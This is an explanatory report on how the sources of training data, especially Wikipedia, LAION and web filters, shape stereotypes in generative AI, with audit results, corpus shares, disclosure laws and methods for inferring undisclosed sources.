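# How the sources of training data shape stereotypes in generative AI

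## What data provenance is and where training data enter an image generator

Training data provenance is the origin and history of the material an AI model learns from, including who made it and how developers selected and processed it. It matters for stereotypes because generative models, which produce new text or pictures in response to a request (a prompt), learn associations about social groups from that material. Much of it comes from the public web, where a page about nurses or Iranians reflects the people who wrote it and the readers they had in mind.

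The term has a wider meaning in law and data management. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of text datasets, uses it to cover sourcing, creation, licensing history and general characteristics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from lineage, the narrower record of what happened to a piece of data as it moved through a system. Licences, though important in copyright law, have very little bearing on stereotypes. The useful facts there are who described a group and which of those descriptions remained after developers filtered the data.

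The record is usually incomplete. Developers gather much of their data by scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal analysis of the generative-AI supply chain, points out that scraping works against keeping track of origins. Companies also hold back what they do know, for fear of losing expertise and business advantage, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance research on language models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, names only broad kinds of training data: publicly available internet material, material from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. (The card also has a section on "image provenance", but there the phrase refers to watermarks and metadata that identify a finished picture as AI-made.)

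A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a social group, whether or not it matches the statistics. Some researchers define it more narrowly. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, count a stereotype in a set of generated images only where an attribute appears more often than it does in reality. For a concept C, such as doctors in the US, and an attribute A that people commonly attach to it, such as being male, their score is

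max(0, P(A | generated images, C) − P*(A | C))

where the first term is the attribute's probability in the generated images and P* is its share in the world. The images contain the stereotype if the score reaches a chosen margin. The measure runs in one direction only: a model that drew mostly female doctors would be biased, but it would score zero, because the common belief is that doctors are men. That distinction is worth keeping. The real-world threshold is more awkward, since it rules out by definition any stereotype that happens to be statistically accurate, and some complaints about image generators concern exactly those.

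### What people mean when they call a generator biased

People who say an image generator stereotypes may mean that its pictures misrepresent the world, depart from the training data, or lower a group's standing. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

Researchers often test image generators by comparing their images with real-world statistics. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released image generators, and compared them with US workforce figures. Women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce figures but between 1% and 18% of scientists in the images, depending on the model. Some errors go against the stereotype. Women make up 82% of US social workers, yet three of the four models drew social workers as men more than 70% of the time.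 The results also depend on which workforce figure is used for comparison. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% women) or a housekeeping cleaner (about 89%), so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%.

A generator can fail this test without adding any distortion. Suppose that 95% of the captioned pictures of engineers in a training set show men, while the workforce is 84% male. A model that draws men 95% of the time reproduces its data accurately but overstates the share of men in the workforce. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined software that attaches descriptive tags to photographs. They treat comparison with a reference population and comparison with the system's own training set as separate methods, each based on a different belief about what has gone wrong. Bias amplification, in the strict sense, is a greater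 imbalance in a model's outputs than in the comparable part of its training data, so nobody can measure it directly without access to that data. Several papers, including Gupta and Brown's, instead use "amplification" for a gap between the generated pictures and the workforce.

Images can be criticized for how they affect a group's social standing even when their proportions are accurate. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, discuss Safiya Noble's analysis of commercial image search, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results were roughly accurate for the US at the time. Engelmann and Susser argue that they still reinforced an association that assigns women lower status, though they grant that there are reasonable arguments against deliberately inaccurate results. They judge a depiction by whether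 it helps or hinders people in taking part in society as equals, and they hold that no metric can decide that.

Some demeaning content has nothing to do with proportions, so counting the men and women in images would not detect it. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that tags a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume". In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people from the Global South probed image generators for failures, the most common demeaning pattern was socioeconomic bias in how places were depicted. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, also found that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies.

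### How a generator learns from text and captioned pictures

Developers train a language model on a corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. They assemble it from books, code, reference works such as Wikipedia, and many web pages, a large number of which come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They also set each source's sampling weight, which is its share of the training examples. This can differ from the source's share of the stored text because developers may repeat a small, well-edited source several times during training.

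During training, the model learns to predict text. Software splits the text into short pieces, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece. Small adjustments to the model's internal numbers then make the correct piece more probable. Each word also acquires an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for related words. If "nurse" often appears near "she", the model retains that pattern because it improves the predictions. But text is an unrepresentative sample of the world, because people tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what they take for granted, which researchers call reporting bias. A corpus may well mention "male nurses" more often than "female nurses" in a country where most nurses are women.

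Image generators learn from image–caption pairs, which are pictures stored with text that describes them. The text is often the alternative text that web authors supply for people who cannot see the picture. LAION, a family of public datasets, consists of pairs taken from Common Crawl. A model can extract co-occurrences from these pairs, such as the word "nurse" appearing in the caption of a picture that shows a woman.

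Two components of Stable Diffusion learn from pairs of images and captions. One is CLIP, a type of model trained to place images and their captions close together in a single embedding space. Its text encoder turns the generator's prompt into embeddings. The other is the diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to training images, using their captions as a guide. To make a new image, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt's embeddings.

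A picture of a scientist's face, unlike a sentence about a scientist, has to show an apparent age, sex and skin colour. The prompt "a photo of a scientist" is underspecified because it states none of these. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, give this as one reason why bias in pictures is so hard to remove. The norms of the training data and the training process fill in whatever the prompt leaves open.

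### Four points of entry

Commercial products add other components to the image generator. *Stable Bias*, a 2023 audit by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, therefore uses the term "text-to-image systems" for these sets of modules, which all contribute to the final image. Training data enter such a system at four points, and the data at each point can have a different provenance.

Training text enters through the language model that handles the request. In prompt rewriting, this model expands the user's prompt before the image is generated, and it may specify the nurse's sex when it adds the uniform and the hospital corridor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses a reasoning model and live web search to develop a basic prompt. The search results are another source, though they are not training data. An encyclopaedia article with no illustrations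 could therefore affect an image through the language model.

Training data also enter through the text encoder. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs that OpenAI never released. Part of the generator's training data was therefore undisclosed, even though its image dataset was public. Other generators use encoders trained only on text.

Developers filter the image–caption pairs before training the diffusion model on them, using classifiers trained on other datasets to select pictures that count as "aesthetic" or "safe for work". Luccioni and colleagues report that the makers of DALL·E 2, an earlier OpenAI generator, noticed that their attempt to filter out explicit content had made its biases worse. The captions may also come from another model rather than the web. For *PromptEcho* (2026), a method for tuning image generators, the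 developers used a model called Qwen3-VL-32B to describe about 100,000 images, typically in 200 to 400 words each. The provenance of such a caption includes the training data of the model that wrote it.

The last point of entry is later tuning. With human feedback, annotators choose between alternative outputs, and developers combine the choices into a numerical reward. Engelmann and Susser object that this can reduce even sharply divergent views to one average target. Feedback can also be automatic. In *PromptEcho*, the generator makes a group of images for a prompt, a second model scores the images using both the pictures and text, and the scores are used to update the generator. Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 popular systems that all started from Stable Diffusion models and found that the diversity of their outputs seemed to depend on how each developer had adapted the base model.

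### From the first audits to current models

Studies from 2022 and 2023 set the pattern for this line of work. In one of the first, Bianchi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of the face of" a person in each of ten occupations, generating 100 images per occupation. They used CLIP to match each image to the nearest of a few demographic categories. By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in US data, and every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was a woman. The method forces each face into one of two genders and one of three races, so the exact figures are rough, but a gap of 43 points is hard to explain by that alone. The model also had a default for objects, with 99% of front doors looking more like its North American doors than its African or Asian ones.

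Luccioni and colleagues compared images by visual similarity instead of labelling faces, because invented people have no actual gender or ethnicity. They generated 2,040 reference images from 68 prompts that combined gender and ethnicity terms, grouped them into 24 clusters, and checked which clusters the images for 146 professions fell into. The results loosely matched US labour statistics but under-represented women and Black people, to different degrees in different systems. In the more balanced professions, where women were on average 47% of workers, clusters associated with the word "woman" contained 32% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% of those from DALL·E 2.

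The problem persists in newer models. In Gupta and Brown's comparison, the share of men rose from 77% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 81% in the later SDXL, then fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Those are older open models, but recent commercial ones show similar gaps. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports that Google's Imagen-4 Fast over-represents white people by 20% in occupation prompts. When prompts left demographics out, every model in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026) over-represented people under 40, and most over-represented white people. Chinese models had much the same defaults as Western ones. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that stereotypes were more severe for nationalities with a smaller presence on the internet. This correlation suggests that training data play a part, but it has other possible explanations.

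Most of this work counts faces in single photographs. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models on photos, storyboards and four-panel comics. Each of its 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, describes two people and leaves open which of them a statement applies to. In one prompt, a grandson and his grandfather try to book an Uber, and "one" of them struggles with the app. One author labelled each image as biased if they judged that it implied the stereotypical answer (here, the grandfather), and otherwise as counter-biased or neutral. A check on 390 images showed almost perfect agreement between annotators.

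The four proprietary models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, produced biased photos 25.9% of the time. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The two open models scored near zero, largely because they followed the prompts too poorly for their images to imply any answer.

Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats bring out biases that photos leave implicit. Their examples support this, with a truck driver who fails at a task through incompetence and an optometrist who fails because of a busy schedule. The overall increase in biased images is harder to interpret, because counter-biased images also increase. Averaged across the proprietary models, counter-biased images rise from about 11% of photos to 37% of comics, while neutral images fall from about 62% to 18%. Among images that implied an answer, roughly 70% of the photos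 were stereotypical, compared with only 54% of the comics. Much of the increase seems to occur because a comic has to show who did what.

Park and colleagues also gave the same situations to two language models and asked for stories. GPT-5.5's were biased 24% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 31%, close to the rate for photos. Similar rates can have different causes, so this does not show that the pictures inherit their stereotypes from text. If a generator draws the grandfather frowning at his phone, the association could have come from the language model's corpus, the text encoder, captioned photographs of old men, or a reward during tuning. Luccioni and colleagues found it hard to tell which module was responsible for a system's behaviour. Data attribution methods address this problem by estimating which training examples most influenced a given output, but outsiders do not have the examples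 for most commercial systems. Explaining the mechanism therefore requires establishing which part of an output an investigator can trace to which source.

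## How much of the training data comes from Wikipedia

Wikipedia makes up between 0.04% and 8.6% of the training text in published recipes for language models. Developers start from much the same articles, so much of this variation comes from the size of the rest of the corpus and from decisions about how often to repeat a small source. These percentages don't capture all of Wikipedia's influence, because some developers have also used its articles to decide which other web pages to keep.

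### Stored size and sampling weight

Developers measure text in tokens, the short pieces that a model learns to predict. Suppose a corpus holds N tokens, and n of them come from one source. The source's share by size is n/N. Developers choose its sampling weight, w, which is the share of training examples drawn from it. Training on T tokens then uses wT tokens from the source, or wT/n passes through it. Dividing w by n/N gives the factor by which the developers favoured the source.

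*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a training corpus of 499 billion tokens: 410 billion from filtered Common Crawl, 19 billion from a collection of web pages called WebText2, 67 billion from two collections of books, and 3 billion from English Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the corpus, but OpenAI gave it a sampling weight of 3%, about five times its share by size. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, and 3% of that is 9 billion, or three passes through Wikipedia. The paper gives 3.4 passes. The difference seems to come from rounding, since the published weights add up to 101%, so the factor of five is approximate too.

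The developers undersampled Common Crawl, which made up 82% of the stored text but only 60% of the training examples, and training covered less than half of it. They favoured WebText2, as they did Wikipedia. WebText2 was under 4% of the stored text but 22% of the examples, and training made 2.9 passes through it, compared with 3.4 for Wikipedia. OpenAI's researchers accepted that the model might learn some repeated passages too closely in exchange for higher-quality text.

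Three years later, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models. Wikipedia made up 83 gigabytes of about 4.75 terabytes, or 1.7%, but had a sampling weight of 4.5%, about 2.6 times its share of the data. That factor is smaller than GPT-3's, but the larger LLaMA models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. About 63 billion of those tokens came from Wikipedia, some six times as many as for GPT-3, and they were drawn from 20 language editions instead of one.

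### What recent open corpora contain

Since then, Wikipedia's share of training data has mostly fallen. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), describes early corpora as mostly web pages and wiki text. Developers later added books and academic writing, and then larger amounts of code and mathematics.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents one of the few large models whose training data anyone can inspect. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks contribute 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens, or 0.04%, while Common Crawl supplies 76%. The developers tripled the amount of code and more than quadrupled the mathematical web pages, but they cut Wikipedia from the 3.69 billion tokens they had collected. Their stated principle was that a small source, however valuable, may have little effect among trillions of tokens and is better kept for a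 later stage of training. The mixture was still in use in November 2026, when *SwaFlow* (2026) reported a set of models trained on it. After 2 trillion tokens of training, such a model has processed 30% of the Wikipedia text once, which is about 0.8 billion tokens. GPT-3 processed more than ten times as many Wikipedia tokens.

The chip maker NVIDIA follows a different policy for its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a first phase of training on varied data and a second on mostly high-quality data, such as Wikipedia. NVIDIA kept that mixture in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and adapted it in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), where the second phase begins about three quarters of the way through training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the report on the Soofi S model, puts Wikipedia's share in Nemotron 3 Nano at 0.6% in the first phase and 1.3%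 in the second. Soofi S used less. English Wikipedia made up only 0.22% of its first phase, even though its developers repeated the 10 billion tokens five times.

The highest share is 8.6%, in the data used to train a model called Comma. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes the corpus behind it, which contains only public-domain and openly licensed text and so leaves out most of the web. Before training, the researchers filtered and reweighted the corpus. They assumed that their smaller sources were of high quality and repeated them six times. The 8.6% is text from English-language wikis run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. Small research models can also have high shares. The mixture in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) is 6% Wikipedia, but it holds only 60 billion tokens.

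The last column below is the sampling weight multiplied by the length of training, or the number of passes multiplied by the stored size.

| Model | Source | Wikipedia's share of training | Passes | Wikipedia tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 3% | 3.4 | about 10 billion |
| LLaMA, larger models | Touvron and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.45 | about 63 billion |
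| Comma, 1 trillion tokens | *The Common Pile v0.1* | 8.6% (all Wikimedia wikis) | 6 | about 86 billion |
| Olmo 3 | *Olmo 3* | 0.04% (with Wikibooks) | 1 | about 2.5 billion |
| Soofi S, first phase | *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* | 0.22% (English only) | 5 | about 50 billion |
| Research model, 2.5 billion parameters | *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | 6% | 0.8 | about 3 billion |

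Olmo 3 and the small research model were trained on nearly the same amount of Wikipedia text, although Wikipedia's share of their training data differs by a factor of about 140. The share seems the better guide to how much weight Wikipedia's description of a group carries relative to descriptions from other sources. The number of times a model trains on Wikipedia matters more for whether it memorises a particular passage, since repetition increases memorisation.

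For most models, neither figure is public. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Only three releases met the criterion for reporting which domains their data came from, and none of the three was among the 27 that published a model's weights but not its training data. Meta named its sources and their proportions for the first LLaMA but gave no equivalent list for later versions, so the 4.5% figure may not apply to them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is typical of current disclosures. It divides 23.8 trillion tokens into English web, multilingual web, code, science and technical subjects, and "other", and Wikipedia could be in several of these categories.

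### How Wikipedia shapes the rest of the corpus

Raw web data contain a lot of spam, repeated menus and broken text, so developers use quality filters to decide which pages to keep. Some filters are simple rules about length or punctuation. Others need examples of good writing, and for several years Wikipedia was a common choice.

One method of filtering web pages uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia. The model assigns a probability to each stretch of a page, and a page with very low probability counts as unlike Wikipedia. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus in the Olmo line, describes this as the approach of CCNet, the software Meta used on LLaMA's Common Crawl data. Filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia can affect much more of the training data than Wikipedia supplies directly. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes a replica of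 a smaller GPT-3 model trained on 453 gigabytes of English text. Wikipedia made up 12 gigabytes, and another 292 gigabytes, nearly two thirds of the total, came from Common Crawl pages that a filter had selected for their resemblance to Wikipedia's style.

Touvron and colleagues used Wikipedia's references to filter the Common Crawl part of their corpus, which supplied 67% of the training examples. They trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from pages picked at random, then discarded every page it did not classify as a reference. A page that Wikipedia did not cite could still be kept if it resembled the pages Wikipedia does cite. A news report has a good chance of passing this test, probably a better one than a personal blog about life as a nurse.

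Other datasets used for training also contain Wikipedia text. Many sites reproduce its articles, which its licence allows, and web crawls also collect Wikipedia directly. Schaul, Chen and Tiku analysed C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, for the *Washington Post* in 2023 and found that wikipedia.org was the second-largest site in it, with about 0.2% of the tokens. C4 made up 15% of LLaMA's training data, and the 4.5% attributed to Wikipedia doesn't include the Wikipedia text in C4.

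Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, limits this but may not end it. The Common Pile treated any two documents, even from different sources, as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. That test would catch a full copy of an article but miss three paragraphs copied into a longer page. Olmo 3 removed repeats within its web data but, by design, kept one copy of each repeated passage.

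More recently, Wikipedia has also entered training data through synthetic text, which a language model writes from a source document. The Soofi S corpus includes a dataset called SYNTH, made from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. They yielded 79.6 million pieces of text, or more than 1,300 per article on average. With two passes, the English part of SYNTH contributes 120 billion tokens to the first phase of training, compared with 50 billion from English Wikipedia. The published breakdown by category counts SYNTH as general instruction data, so the "Wiki" category covers less than a third of the English text that derives mainly from Wikipedia. The selection of articles also matters, because the synthetic text is unlikely to add what those 58,698 articles leave out.

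At least one major corpus no longer uses Wikipedia as its standard of good writing. Olmo 3 trained its quality classifier on instruction data, chat transcripts and explanations written for laypeople. Such a filter favours text that resembles a helpful answer, so findings about the older filters may not apply to it.

### Whose writing the older filters preferred

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed test of such a filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. OpenAI had described GPT-3's filter without releasing it, so they rebuilt it as a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. It uses the words and short phrases in a document to estimate the probability that the document belongs with the good examples. These were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that had been popular on Reddit. The contrasting set was 240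 million words of unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier correctly classified 92% of new documents.

To compare writing from places with different populations, the researchers collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They then matched the schools to census and education data. For 968 of the schools, they could estimate how the average score varied with each local characteristic while holding the others constant.

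Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each of these differences goes with a rise of about one percentage point in the average score:

- a county population that is 14 points more urban
- a neighbourhood where 17 points more of the adults have degrees
- a doubling of local home values
- a school four times the size

Each of these effects is small. They add up when one place has all the advantages and another has none, but together the characteristics explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

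Subject matter affected scores much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than articles about food, and those about sport 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. This is relevant to stereotypes because people who describe their own group tend to write in the first person, so a filter that scores such writing lower would favour accounts by outsiders, although Gururangan and colleagues did not test for that.

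They also checked whether the score matched what readers would call quality. It did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

Gururangan and colleagues showed that a filter meant to remove junk can also score writers differently depending on where they live. Wikipedia was one of three reference sources, however, so its share of the filter's preference is unknown. The census figures describe the area around each school, not the students who wrote the articles. The study also measured scores without training a language model on the filtered text, so it leaves open how much the filter changes what a model learns about rural or poorer people.

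### Who writes Wikipedia and whom it covers

Anyone may edit Wikipedia, but a fairly small number of people have written most of it. Gururangan and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that these people are mostly men and are less often from rural areas, which also receive thinner coverage. Surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation have repeatedly found that well under a fifth of editors are women. Campaigns to recruit more women have not closed the gap.

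English Wikipedia also has far more biographies of men than of women. Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes and counts biographies of women, put women's share at about 20% in 2025, up from roughly 15% a decade earlier. Editors' choices explain only part of the gap. Wikipedia also requires published sources about a person, and newspapers and historians have written more about men. Whatever the cause, the training text contains about four biographies of men for every one of a woman. A developer who repeats Wikipedia five times in the training data keeps that ratio but gives it more weight relative to other sources.

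Gururangan and colleagues describe English Wikipedia's coverage as dominated by an Anglo-American perspective, even though its articles cover the whole world. As an illustration, they list the ten people it mentions most often: seven US presidents, two central figures in Christianity, and Queen Victoria, the only woman. That list dates from 2022 or earlier, and counting mentions doesn't measure how the articles describe people from elsewhere. A reader in Nairobi might object more to who wrote the articles on Kenya, and from what sources, than to how many there are.

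None of this makes Wikipedia worse than the rest of the web. Its editors debate neutrality and remove abuse, which most sites don't do, and a corpus without Wikipedia could easily contain harsher descriptions of the same groups. It takes experiments to determine whether Wikipedia text makes a model more or less biased, and the section on text sources covers that question.

### Languages with little other text

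Wikipedia's share of a whole corpus, whether 0.04% or 4.5%, can be very misleading for a single language. For LLaMA, Meta filtered non-English pages out of its Common Crawl data but included Wikipedia in 20 languages, among them Bulgarian, Catalan and Slovenian. Some text in those languages will have come in through other sources, but Wikipedia was the only source Meta chose for them. Most of what LLaMA learned about people from Bulgarian text therefore probably came from Bulgarian Wikipedia.

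Wikipedia's share of the stored text also varies by language. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) breaks down MassiveText, a large corpus of that period, by language. The English web text was about 121 times as large as English Wikipedia, whereas the German web text was only 27 times as large as German Wikipedia. The developers evened this out by giving Wikipedia one eleventh of the weight of web pages in both languages. They could do little about the languages with the least text. The corpus had 483 billion tokens of English web text, but only 2.2 billion of Swahili and 0.6 billion of Urdu.

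In the newer Soofi S corpus, Wikipedia makes up about 0.5% of the stored German text but less than 0.1% of everything else, even though German text is plentiful. The share can be much higher for small languages. In *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025, Jacob Judah cited 2020 research estimating that Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training data for systems translating some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. Judah also cited a German team that, in 2022, could find no other easily accessible online source for 27 languages.

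In such a language, a handful of editors can write much of the text a model is trained on. If they write little about women, or translate their articles from English, there may be no large body of newspaper and forum text to offset the effect. Some of these Wikipedia editions also contain much unchecked machine translation, which is covered later with AI-written text. Outsiders can seldom measure how much a model depends on Wikipedia in these languages, because only two of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman checked met the criterion for reporting the languages in their data.

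### Pictures and their captions

Wikipedia may make up a smaller share of image datasets than of text datasets, because its articles contain many words for each picture. A long article on nursing might add only three photographs and their alternative texts to an image dataset, and none of the rest of the article.

LAION is the best-documented source of image–caption pairs. To build LAION-5B, released in 2022, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues searched Common Crawl's records for image tags with alternative text. They downloaded the pictures and dropped very small files and very short texts. They then used CLIP to convert each picture and each text into an embedding, and kept only pairs whose embeddings were similar enough. For English, the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.28, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The filtering reduced about 50 billion candidates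 to 5.85 billion pairs, about 2.3 billion of them with English text. The published dataset contains captions and links to the pictures, but not the pictures.

CLIP serves as the standard for filtering image-text pairs, as Wikipedia did for filtering text. The filter keeps a pair if it resembles the matches that CLIP learned from OpenAI's undisclosed data. If CLIP recognises some people or customs less well, the filter will remove pictures of them more often, and a list of source websites would not reveal this.

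Most of what is known about those websites comes from Andy Baio and Simon Willison, who in 2022 examined 12 million images from a subset of LAION that Stable Diffusion's developers had used. Nearly half of the images came from only 100 sites. Pinterest, where users collect pictures from elsewhere, supplied 8.5%, and blogs hosted by WordPress supplied 6.8%. Wikimedia's sites supplied about 74,000 images, or 0.6%. The proportions in the full dataset may differ, because the sample is only about half a percent of LAION's English image-text pairs and a classifier had selected its pictures for attractiveness. Still, people use the top sites to share pictures, sell products and find decorations, so a picture of a nurse there could well be a stock photograph or an advertisement for a uniform.

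Some datasets consist entirely of pictures from Wikipedia. The largest well-known one is WIT, which Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues released in 2021. It has 37.6 million image-text examples in 108 languages, drawn from 11.5 million different images. Each example can include the caption under the picture, the description on the image's page, and the surrounding section of the article, so the text is much richer than typical alt text. But WIT is less than 1% of the size of LAION-5B. It would have little influence on a generator trained on both unless the developer gave it a high sampling weight, as OpenAI did for Wikipedia's text in GPT-3. In current commercial systems, Wikipedia's main influence on pictures is more likely to come through the language model that rewrites the prompt, and developers seldom publish how much of that model's training data comes from Wikipedia.

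## How researchers infer the sources of undisclosed models

Few companies say how much of a model's training text came from Wikipedia, or which websites its training pictures came from, so researchers infer these sources from the model's output. They may ask the model to complete a sentence from a particular book, compare its answers with a known body of writing, or estimate which training examples contributed most to a picture. A model can produce the same output after learning from a different source, so all of these methods need a comparison, which several published studies lack.

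### What developers must now disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers must name large public datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and list the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Such a list would almost certainly include Wikipedia, but it would not show how heavily the provider sampled it during training.

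The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went to providers on 24 August.

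California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since January 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's twelve disclosure topics. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, the kinds of data and the number of items, which they can estimate for datasets that keep changing. They must also say when they collected the data, whether and why they cleaned or processed it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law does not expressly require a list of individual works, and none of the twelve topics is the sampling weight, so a company could comply without revealing whether it trained its model on Wikipedia once or five times.

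xAI, which develops the Grok models, is challenging the law in court. It argues that the law compels speech and that even a partial account of its sources would help rivals choose their data. California's lawyers reply that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law for xAI, and an appeals court heard the company's case on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force.

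OpenAI's published summary of its training data names much the same broad sources as the system card for its image generator. According to Popular AI, the summary also lists synthetic data and dates the start of collection to around 2018. "Public material" could mean an encyclopaedia, a stock-photo site or a forum. The summary also covers several systems together, without separating the image generator's data from the language model's.

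Lawsuits can force a company to disclose more about its training data, though perhaps not everything. *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* (Law360) describes a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material, and the judge doubted that the list was complete.

### Removing a word from a sentence

A cloze test removes a word from a passage and asks a model to restore it. Researchers usually remove a name, because names should be hard to guess without having seen the passage. Kent Chang and colleagues used the test in 2023 to find out which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. The models had memorised a book better when its passages appeared more often on the web. A model that trained only on quotations from a book can therefore pass the test.

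Spennemann (2025), in *The Origins and Veracity of References ‘Cited’ by Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, applied the test to academic writing, using ten sentences from each of three books on archaeology and related subjects, among them Bruce Pascoe's *Dark Emu*. Half the sentences came from pages that anyone can read in the Google Books preview. Spennemann tested four systems, all now old: ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT for academics called ScholarGPT, and DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company.

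None of the models did well. ScholarGPT scored highest, restoring the missing word in 42.5% of attempts, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 24.2%. Most of the sentences that the models reliably restored came from pages outside the preview, so the preview doesn't explain the successes.

Some of the successes were probably guesses. In one sentence from *Dark Emu*, people in Australia shoot at beer cans with "police-issue" pistols, and three of the four models supplied the missing word, "Glock", every time. Spennemann checked for guessing by removing different words from the same sentence, since a model that had memorised the sentence should be able to restore each of them. One passage names the anthropologists Boas, Kroeber and Sapir, in that order. The three OpenAI models always restored "Kroeber", but when Spennemann removed "Sapir" instead, they offered other anthropologists, most often Lowie.

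A poor score is harder to interpret, because a model may train on a book once, changing its parameters slightly, and still be unable to reproduce a single sentence. Spennemann's abstract claims only that the test could not show that any model had been trained on the full texts, but the article's discussion treats the poor scores as proof that the books were not in the training data, which doesn't follow. The study did not test sentences from books published after training ended, which would have shown how often guessing succeeds, or passages known to be in the training data, which would have shown how often models fail to recall text they were trained on. Without these comparisons, a score of 24% or 42% is difficult to interpret.

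### References that also appear on Wikipedia

Spennemann's evidence for Wikipedia as a source comes from a different part of the study. In February 2025 Spennemann asked each of the three newer models for 50 references on each of four subjects: archaeological theory, Pacific archaeology, Australian archaeology, and cultural values in heritage management. Spennemann then checked on Google Scholar whether each work existed, and compared the results with references that GPT-3.5 had given in 2023.

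| Model | References checked | Fictitious | Missing words restored in the cloze test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 560 | 58% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 10% | 24.2% |
| ScholarGPT | 136 | 26% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 200 | 7% | 33.3% |

Every genuine reference that the OpenAI models and DeepSeek produced also appeared on Wikipedia. Spennemann concludes that at least some, and perhaps most, of the models' information about these works comes from Wikipedia pages rather than the works themselves.

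This is plausible, given how many developers train on Wikipedia. But the match supports the conclusion only if works that a model learned about elsewhere would often be missing from Wikipedia. Well-known books also appear in reading lists, reviews, library catalogues and the bibliographies of other papers. If Wikipedia cites 95% of works as well known as the ones the models named, a single match is only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely when the model learned the reference from Wikipedia as when it learned it elsewhere.

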